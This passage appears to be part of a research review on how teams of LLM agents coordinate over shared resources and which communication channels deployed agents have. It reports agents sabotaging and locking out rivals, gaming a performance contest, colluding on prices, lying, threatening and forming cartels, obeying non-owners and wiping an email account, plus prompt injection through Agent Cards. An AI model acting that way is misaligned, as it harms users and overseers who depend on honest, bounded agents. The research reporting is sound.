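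Silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients and peer-to-peer teams with 69.5%. With Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. The silent teams had only five runs per scenario, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference for Opus 5.

GPT-5.6-terra scored 66.6% with messages and 63.4% without, but the difference may be a technical accident. The software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in nearly every run without messages with this model. At least 63 urgent patients, about 3% of all the urgent patients in those runs, then called a retired agent, and none got an appointment in time. Answering their calls could have removed most of the difference.

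The shared notes probably explain why messages added so little. The next agent to handle a patient will look at the notes on the record, while a message reaches only the agent that the sender thought to contact. Sending a message also ended the sender's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking delayed its own patient's booking. This delay might explain why messages did harm with Opus 5, but the evidence is weak because instructions to book before sending any message worked well, and so did a set of instructions without that rule.

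Opus 5 agents often failed to act on facts they had. In the scenarios with scattered facts, the acting agent had all the relevant information by its last action for 57% of the patients missed. It often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Giving the peer-to-peer team instructions, such as when to displace a routine appointment and how to act on news from relatives, raised its success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators reached 84.3% and 74.2%, but they didn't get these instructions. The original comparison may have favored the coordinators instead, because the researchers had chosen clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

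### A queue before a software release

The three release scenarios used only the two Claude models. Four agents each have to fix a code change, get it through automated tests and merge it into a shared codebase before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the changes need 130 minutes on a single testing machine, but only 105 are available. One change closes a security hole, while another adds a formatting option that nobody needs until later in the month, so the best plan is to leave out the formatting change.

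In the peer-to-peer teams, each agent gets one turn every five simulated minutes, and each turn starts with a feed of recent comments on the changes. These teams merged 81% of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators.

When a team merged two changes, it merged the more valuable one first in only 19% to 49% of cases, compared with about half for a random order and at least 97% for coordinators. The queue was first come, first served, so the agents may simply have joined it as soon as their changes were ready.

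In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Giving agents the release manager's priority order, without a lead, raised the score to 97% for Opus 5 and 67% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% when also instructed to drop the lowest-priority change. These tests had only four or five runs each, and the coordinator, which scored 79% with either model, never received the priority order. Still, the large changes suggest that the team needed an agreed ranking more than it needed a lead.

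### Sent but not read in time

The personal-assistant scenarios come closest to isolating a failure of the channel itself. In one, four colleagues share a dinner order with a $92 limit. Darius has coeliac disease and could have an expensive gluten-free meal, but he told his assistant in a note that two gluten-free side dishes are enough for him and he would prefer the others to eat properly. An order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

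Only Darius's agent can read this note, and another agent may be the one that pays. The shared cart lists the dishes but not the reasons for them, so a colleague's agent might think Darius's small dinner is a mistake and try to correct it. Averaged over all 25 scenarios, coordinators, which could read everyone's notes, honoured the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Peer-to-peer teams honoured it in 44% and 37% of runs, respectively, and silent teams rarely did.

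All the agents work at the same time, and one turn can include many actions. An agent doesn't see a message that arrives during its turn until the turn ends. Suppose Elena's agent begins a turn at 6:00 in which it chooses a restaurant, fills the cart and pays. Darius's agent sends his request at 6:02, and Elena's agent pays at 6:04. Elena's agent sees the request only after its turn ends, when it has already placed the order.

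A record of sent messages would show that the request went out two minutes before the payment. But the request wasn't yet in the context of Elena's agent, so it had no effect on this decision. The agents could look up their past messages during a turn, but this didn't happen automatically.

Paliskara and colleagues measured each step in the runs that ended in an order or a booking. The ranges cover the four models they tested.

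| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The request went to the deciding agent before it committed | 94–99% |
| The request was in that agent's context when it committed | 47–67% |
| The group honoured the request when it was in context | 56–68% |
| The group honoured the request when it was not | 19–36% |

These figures count the request as both sent and in context when the requester's own agent made the final decision.

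Agents that wait for messages may also be more careful in other ways, so the last two rows don't prove that reading the request made the difference. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It repeated failed runs by Claude teams, either unchanged or with a software check that blocked payment while the paying agent had unread messages.

When the failed runs were repeated unchanged, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. The original failures were partly bad luck, so any remedy has to beat those rates. With the check, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded, respectively. Letting only a designated lead pay did no better than repeating the runs unchanged, at 47.4% and 29.4%, presumably because a lead can also pay before reading its messages. These rates cover only runs that had already failed once, so they aren't comparable with the coordinators' 88% and 75%.

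Late delivery doesn't explain everything, since groups ignored the request in about a third or more of runs even when it was in context. The check also delays payment, which gives agents more time to correct the order. In one version of the analysis, after accounting for whether the request had arrived, 10 points of the improvement remained for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5.

Agents also undid each other's choices. In 65% to 77% of runs, at least one agent changed the order in a way that went against the request. According to an Opus 5 judge, in more than half of the Claude runs an agent made a claim about a person that had no basis in anything it had read. Such claims could mislead even agents that read every message before paying.

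Written rules helped, but perhaps less reliably than a software check would. The researchers gave Claude agents house rules that included consulting everyone before ordering and leaving other people's items alone unless their assistants agreed. Success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. But agents still made more than 90% of the harmful changes to other users' items before the affected user's agent had sent any message.

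### Faster delivery and better reading

In the agent organisations of *Avalon-M1* (2026), a private message never interrupts the recipient's current work and waits at most until the end of the recipient's turn. The delay is short if the recipient takes small steps, but in a longer turn the recipient can make the whole decision that the message was meant to influence before reading it.

Reading every message has drawbacks when there are many. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes an inbox that keeps messages outside an agent's context until the agent selects them. In one test, agents read only 16 of 32 messages, starting with those whose senders had paid a stake. They made the right decision 98% of the time and used half as many tokens as when every message went straight into their contexts. Selecting messages this way helps only if senders pay stakes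 on the important ones, and a request can expire before any agent reads it.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when their messages arrive quickly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two programming agents different features to add to the same code. Each message appeared in the recipient's next step, so the recipient didn't have to finish a long turn before seeing it. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both. Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague messages, wrote too late to influence a decision, and broke promises about what they would build.

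The problem persists in a newer model. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested agents on 155 pairs of requests that could come from different programmers. When the requests called for conflicting edits to the same code, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so 16% of the time. When the two pieces of code only had to fit together, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time and the two agents 57%.

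Letting the agents communicate recovered only a small part of this loss. They usually wrote about the right topics, but they read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then built something else. Every pair of requests had a solution that satisfied both users. When a computing budget can't cover everyone's jobs, agents face the same difficulties and also have to decide whose jobs won't run.

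### Queues, prices and truces among copies of Claude

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments from August 2026 in which agents competed for resources or pursued incompatible goals. All the agents were Claude models, often copies of the same model, and some results are anecdotes from individual runs.

In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

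This can happen even when every agent understands the system. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random. Each agent gets a tenth of the capacity. If one agent raises its rate to 30 a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets 77% of the capacity. If all ten do the same, each is back to a tenth, and the system has 30 times as many requests to process. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could let agents agree on rules, but doesn't report running the experiment with one, so we can't tell from the 2.4 million requests how much a channel would have helped.

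A similar problem arose in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Anthropic doesn't report how many games were played or compare them with games without communication. Still, the result is consistent with the server experiments, in which silent copies that reasoned alike all moved together.

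In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price, and each set its own retail price to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private back-channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

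When Anthropic removed all direct communication, agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers in fierce competition would also end up at the same price, just above cost. Without figures for prices or profits, it's hard to tell whether the agents were colluding or competing, or how much the back-channel added. The experiment shows that agents can still react to each other after a channel is closed, and visible prices might be enough for them to avoid a price war.

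In the best-documented experiment, which had 120 runs per model, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They soon began undoing and sabotaging each other's work. Some locked the others out of the system, and some disguised harmful programs as another agent's.

Agents could still leave text for each other in files or in the messages describing each code change. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, they used this text to apologise, explain their conflicting instructions and propose a truce. They then removed the harmful programs and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

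The older models could have left the same kinds of messages, so the difference must come from how the models used those messages. A truce also doesn't mean that every user was satisfied. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

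Claude agents also had trouble sharing information when they all wanted the same outcome. In another experiment, groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the better one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These figures are much more reliable than those from the job queue because each model had 400 runs.

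Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a web game using a shared forum and code repository. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference to the results. The games were poor under every arrangement, perhaps because the models couldn't judge what makes a game enjoyable.

### Group chat or a safety lead

A lead agent with a narrower job can have a larger effect. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to close the safety gap in *Aligning AI Teams*, again using only Claude models. Their agents share one assignment rather than serve competing users, but the team can still neglect the people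 its work affects.

In one task, a project manager and eight programmers build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals are to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, but the cost limit allows treatment for at most 14, so the team has to choose between the goals. In a second task, a program recommends news articles, and the most popular articles are mostly misinformation.

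In the basic team, the manager hands out the work and nobody can send messages. Srinivasan and colleagues compared this with a group chat for all nine agents, and with a safety lead, a programmer who is responsible for the whole system's safety and may change any file. For the first task, the safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught; for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation. The table shows each arrangement's change in score from the basic team, in percentage points.

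| Model | Sepsis: chat | Sepsis: lead | Sepsis: single agent | News: chat | News: lead | News: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +78.9 | +59.5 | +2.9 | +4.9 | +3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +35.7 | +8.7 | +7.0 | +16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +34.8 | +2.0 | +7.0 | +12.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +0.9 | +9.2 | −0.2 | +13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +4.7 | −0.5 | −5.6 | +14.6 |
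| All five models | +12.5 | +26.4 | +24.1 | +4.3 | +1.5 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the chat helped Mythos Preview a lot but did little or nothing for three of the other models. The safety lead helped more overall and on average brought the team up to the level of a single agent. On the news task, the chat raised the average score slightly more than the lead did. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement, and it raised the average score by 31.8 points on sepsis and 8.5 on news.

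Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the overall result to others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the effect wasn't statistically significant.

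Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system didn't reliably close the sepsis gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. An agent can report a problem in a chat, but someone has to run the program and find the problem first. The safety lead was explicitly responsible for running the program and looking for problems, and was allowed to repair other agents' code.

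## Which channels deployed agents have

In the simulated workplaces, researchers decided which agents could message each other. A deployed agent has only the channels that its developer or user has connected. At the end of 2026, these channels mostly let an agent use tools, hand work to another agent, or talk to the same user's other agents. Agents whose users don't know each other usually have no ready way to find each other, even when the agents draw on the same resource.

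### Handing work to another agent

The main open standard for messages between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In A2A, one agent (the client) gives a task to another (the remote agent). For example, a phone assistant might ask an airline's agent to change a flight.

The client starts with the remote agent's Agent Card, a file with the agent's name, description, skills and network address. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that agents publish their cards at a fixed path on their web domain, so a client that knows the domain can find the card. The A2A Project's earlier guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, lists two other methods. A client can search a registry of cards, or its developer can enter the details by hand.

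The client then sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent either replies directly or opens a task, which passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". The client can wait for the result, check the status at intervals, or have updates sent to it.

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a client can't see the remote agent's tools, memory or plans. It also can't see what other clients have requested, because the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires remote agents to show each client only the tasks it is authorised to see. The 2026 paper *Agent-Canary-Mas* describes A2A as point-to-point, which in the experiments' terms is a private channel between two parties.

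These search methods help an agent find another agent that can do a job. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey for the IETF, which sets internet standards, similarly defines discovery as finding the right tool or agent and learning enough about it to interact. An agent in a commons dilemma needs to find whoever else is using the resource, but a card lists only what an agent offers, so it doesn't show which resources the agent consumes.

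Developers could still use A2A for bargaining, but those on both sides would have to agree on a procedure first. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of one agent asking another, "can you defer your requests?", and notes that the A2A specification doesn't define negotiation.

### How much agents use A2A

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that A2A is in production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, gives more specific examples in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it so that shoppers' agents and merchants' agents can deal with each other, from finding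 a product to paying for it. Both foundations promote the protocol, and neither reports how many agents use it or how many messages they send.

Public cards are rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) checked sites connected with companies that offer APIs, where cards should be more common. Of the 20,185 sites that answered, 65 had a card, about 0.3%.

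Lane reports that only 10 of the 65 cards fully conformed to version 1.0 and that 41 had serious errors. Some cards may have failed because they followed the current version. Lane counts using a field called "supportedInterfaces" and leaving out the card's single web address as errors, but according to Ghumare, version 1.0 replaced the single address with that field.

Neither count measures use inside companies, since a private agent doesn't need a public card. A card also doesn't prove that an agent uses A2A, since Lane found cards that directed clients to servers for a different protocol. Most likely, A2A is in real use within platforms and between business partners, while strangers can reach very few agents on the open web.

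### Tools, teams and colleagues

That other protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is far more common. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, though one developer can account for many downloads.

In a typical exchange, the agent's software asks a server to run a search and gets the results back. Since the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026), requests are no longer part of a continuing session. Two agents that use the same server therefore have no direct way to communicate through it unless its developer builds a tool for that purpose. But a tool that lets several agents read and write the same records can serve as an implicit channel. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues'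 computing-budget scenarios managed their jobs through an MCP tool.

Agents that work for the same user have much better channels. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one session can look up the user's other sessions and write to them by name. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the software delivers messages between tool calls, so the recipient can read them before its next action. In Paliskara and colleagues' personal-assistant scenarios, by contrast, messages waited until the recipient's turn ended. Claude Code also caps message size and lets users hold or refuse messages, and no message from another session can approve an action on the user's behalf.

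Users can also set up a team with a lead, as Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes. Each teammate has a mailbox, a file listing the other members and, in most cases, access to a shared task list. When a teammate claims a task, the software uses a file lock so that two agents can't take the same task. The lock prevents this kind of clash without any conversation, whereas silent copies of the same model failed to avoid it in several experiments. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it uses significantly more tokens than a single session.

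A team like this has one user, so its members have little to bargain over. Agents working for different colleagues come closer to facing a social dilemma, because each employee wants a share of the same budget or computing time. The open-source tool agmsg lets coding agents from different companies join a named team and message each other. *Building effective human-agent teams* reports that new communication channels at Anthropic are public within the company by default, and that staff write notes so that agents can find them. Agents in such a company have something close to the public forum of the experiments, including a lasting record, so the experimental results probably carry over there if they carry over anywhere.

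### An open forum

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a public site resembling Reddit where agents post, comment and vote in forums on different topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents, and *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that Meta had acquired the site.

A post on Moltbook is public, but other agents may not read it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. An agent that proposed a fair division on Moltbook could easily get no answer. In a five-player public goods game, by contrast, the software puts every public message into every agent's context.

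Agents on Moltbook try to influence each other. The same paper cites a study in which 18.4% of posts contained language that encouraged action. This finding doesn't show whether other agents followed the instructions, or whether an agent or a person thought of them. The site's interface limits direct human participation, as *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains, but an owner can still tell an agent what to post.

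*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, also cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A post could therefore have come from a model, its owner or an intruder, and a public record of promises is much less useful when readers can't tell who made them.

### A live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary communication tools using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and tools. Six named agents worked on two servers of the chat service Discord, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. Each had an owner, its own machine and an email account. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

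The agents had both a group channel and a private one, but humans started most of what the agents did. Every 30 minutes, the software prompted each agent to check whether anything needed attention. The agents could have used these check-ins to pursue their own plans, but they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions instead. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered.

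In the games, the program prompts every agent for a message in every round, but a deployed agent may have a suitable channel and never start a negotiation. Its replies may also come too late. If it reads its email only at half-hourly check-ins, a message waits 15 minutes on average, and somebody else could take the last available appointment before the agent reads it.

The agents also had trouble telling who was entitled to instruct them. Shapira and colleagues documented agents obeying people who weren't their owners, disclosing sensitive information, and passing unsafe practices to each other. In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email account and lost access to it.

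The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often such failures occur. They also ran the agents with several users at once, which OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but the agents had no shared resource to manage.

### How these channels compare with the experiments

The next table compares the channels, leaving out MCP because it links agents to tools.

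| Feature | Typical experiment | A2A | Claude Code team | Moltbook | Discord laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents sharing a resource find each other? | Yes, from the start | Only if they already know whom to look for | Yes, within one user's team | Only if both look there | Yes, on the same server |
| Do messages arrive before the action? | Often | Only if sent early enough | Usually, if sent in time | Only if the agent checks the site | Not reliably |
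| Does everyone see them? | Depends on the condition | No | Messages go to named teammates, but the task list is shared | Anyone can look, but few may | Yes, in a shared chat |
| Are identities stable? | Yes | Signatures are optional | Yes, by name | Doubtful | Open to impersonation |
| Are actions visible? | Often, at least as a total | Only the client's own tasks | Partly, through tasks and files | No | Partly |
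| May agents reveal their users' aims? | Usually | The operator decides | Yes, since they share a user | Only in public | Some disclosed too much |

The first row is the most important, because the choice between a public and a private channel hardly matters if agents don't find each other. Games put the players together from the start, so they can't show whether agents would.

Stable identities are also harder to arrange than the table suggests. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a signed card can show who published it but not whether its contents are true. A company might also publish one card for an agent that serves thousands of customers. If that agent broke a promise while serving one customer, another agent that remembered this could punish the next customer for it.

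### Two patients and one appointment

To see what these differences mean in practice, suppose a clinic has one free appointment on Tuesday and one on Thursday. Ana needs to be seen soon, so Tuesday is worth 10 points to her and Thursday only 2. Ben slightly prefers Tuesday, so it is worth 6 points to him and Thursday 5. Each has an agent from a different company, and both agents start looking for an appointment at the same moment.

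If Ana gets Tuesday and Ben gets Thursday, the total is 15 points. If they swap days, the total is 8. If the clinic gives Tuesday to whoever books first and both agents are equally fast, the total averages 11.5. Ben would lose only 1 point by letting Ana have Tuesday, and Ana would gain 8.

Ana's agent can find the clinic's booking agent through its card, or use a booking tool through MCP. Either way it sees the free appointments but not Ben's agent. It could post a request on Moltbook, but that would make Ana's medical needs public, and it would only work if Ben's agent read the post.

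Even if the two agents could talk, Ben's agent would still do best for Ben by taking Tuesday, and it may never meet Ana's agent again, so in theory talk alone won't help. Ben's agent also couldn't check Ana's claim without seeing private medical details. If the same two patients often competed and were equally likely to be the urgent one, each would average 7.5 points instead of 5.75 under a rule that the flexible patient gives way. Most experiments in which talk helped used repeated games like this, but strangers at a clinic usually compete only once.

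The clinic is in a much better position to solve the problem because it receives both requests and can ask each patient for a deadline without telling either about the other. With A2A, its agent could mark Ben's task "input required" and ask whether Thursday would work. It would have to ask before confirming Tuesday, because a completed task accepts no further messages. If Ana's request arrived after the confirmation, the clinic would need another way to reach Ben's agent.

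Ben's agent also needs Ben's permission to give up the better appointment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that A2A leaves authorisation to existing security mechanisms and company policies, and that establishing legal authority between agents takes further arrangements.

A communication channel might make a real difference for colleagues whose agents share a rate-limited service, which accepts only a certain number of requests a minute. Their problem is easier because they will meet again, their company can give the agents a common chat and a record of who used what, and a manager can settle disputes.

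### Pressure for and against better channels

The gap will probably narrow. A2A grew from about 50 supporting organisations to more than 150 in its first year, and the major cloud providers have built it into their platforms. Shopping is also a strong commercial reason to connect agents that serve different people, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have to agree before either user benefits.

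Agents can also communicate without a purpose-built channel. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, shared patient notes served the same purpose as messages for most models, and coding agents already leave comments and files for each other in code repositories. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that agents have also set up unsanctioned message boards.

Text from a stranger is a security risk. A language model reads instructions and ordinary information as the same kind of input, so it may follow a command hidden in a message. This attack is known as prompt injection. Agent Cards carry this risk before any conversation begins. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected 310 cards, of which two human reviewers judged 27 to be suspicious and one to be malicious. The malicious card came from a cryptocurrency service, which wrote that it "should be the top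 recommendation".

Screening such text is possible but imperfect. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine language models to pick out the 28 bad cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 caught all 28 but also flagged 131 harmless cards, or 46%. An agent that screened proposals this strictly would discard nearly half of the honest ones and lose any benefit from reading them.

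Training agents to distrust each other can also backfire. In Vending-Bench Arena, the vending-machine simulation where agents emailed each other privately, Claude agents lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make them resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared from Claude Opus 4.8 when the company left out the training responsible.

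Some operators will have good reasons to keep their agents silent. A hospital can't let an agent discuss a patient with strangers, and a company may not want a competitor to know how urgently it needs something. Processing messages also costs money, possibly more than a better appointment is worth. Agents from different vendors need compatible software to exchange messages, and the Claude Code messaging feature reaches only the same user's sessions.

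Competition law is a further obstacle when the users are rival businesses. Most countries prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices or output. If the agents of two fishing companies agree to catch less, they may protect the fish but may also raise the price, and a regulator could treat the agreement as a cartel. For this reason, the companies' lawyers may well prefer that the agents not communicate at all.

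Communication channels will probably improve fastest inside companies and on platforms with one operator. Agents owned by strangers are more likely to coordinate through whoever runs the resource they share than by talking to each other directly.

### Do games predict anything about deployed agents?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli, the foundation's associate director for research and grants, argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Her main objection is that simple games are too unlike real settings to support general conclusions, while in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, and the classic games probably appear in models' training data.

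The essay adds that models may not be strategic enough for the results to mean much. An agent that cooperates because it hasn't noticed the advantage of defecting might stop once it becomes more capable. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a game about five imaginary fishers is easy to recognise as one.

Tilli proposes studying properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when this leaves it worse off, deceives others or can judge who is trustworthy. Researchers would find out how each property affects groups, and separately measure how strongly particular agents show it. They could test one property in many settings, which should make the result depend less on the wording of any single game.

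The objection about strategic ability now looks weaker. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round dilemmas, the newer models almost always defected, as a player would if it understood the incentives and cared only about its own score. But the worry about recognition remains, because a model could have defected after reading that defection is the textbook answer.

The more realistic simulations support part of Tilli's case. Paliskara and colleagues' agents failed by doing nothing or by paying before they had read a message, and neither mistake is possible in a two-choice game. But the researchers could still interpret the results, since they could measure how much a check for unread messages helped.

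An agent's properties may not carry over between settings either. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Llama agents kept most of their announcements in the fishing game and almost none in the bar game. A trustworthiness score from one game would have been a very poor predictor of behavior in the other. Testing in many settings would reveal this variation, but it might not give researchers one score they could use for prediction.

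The proposal also leaves out channels. The Cooperative AI Foundation limits it to the agents themselves, while acknowledging that the infrastructure around them, which affects whether a message arrives in time, also matters. The essay keeps a role for simulations as tests of specific predictions, and an experiment that changes only the channel and keeps the same agents can be such a test.

### Designing rules around the agents

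Another response is to focus less on individual agents and more on the rules they work under. In the 2026 workshop poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents can each behave well and still ruin a shared resource together. They describe codebases, public databases and computing power as artificial commons, and suggest borrowing from the sanctions, norms and allocation rules that people use. The poster presents a position and a research plan, but no experiments.

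Current agent protocols provide little of what a group needs to govern itself. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, listed these needs, drawing partly on Ostrom's work on shared resources. The list includes a way to admit and remove members, structured debate, voting, and a record that others can check. They found no voting in any of five protocols. A2A had only a partial form of membership, and MCP had only a partial record.

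This finding is narrow because Kang and Diponegoro counted only functions that the specifications define. Agents can already send a vote as ordinary text, and developers could add voting to A2A as an extension, though none of its four official extensions does this. Many shared resources can also be managed without a vote. The clinic, for example, only needs a rule for comparing deadlines and the power to apply it.

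Enforcement is the harder part. Binding contracts worked well in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but the program enforced them. A clinic can enforce its own booking rules, and a company can enforce a computing budget. But nobody can enforce limits when agents from many companies overload a free public database whose owner can't tell them apart. Even enforceable rules may not help. In Rehm's fishery, binding laws had no clear effect on how many groups avoided starvation.

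Whoever controls the resource may also write the rules in their own favour. A clinic could give the best appointments to its most profitable patients and call this efficient scheduling. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that people should have a say in the values built into such institutions, but they don't explain in the poster how patients would get that say.

The agents' own properties still matter when there are rules. If the clinic gives the Tuesday appointment to whoever reports the earlier deadline, Ben's agent gains by making up an early deadline. The clinic could ask for a doctor's referral, which would make lying harder, but it would then have to check the referral and handle more private information. How strict the rule needs to be depends on how often the agents lie when lying benefits them.
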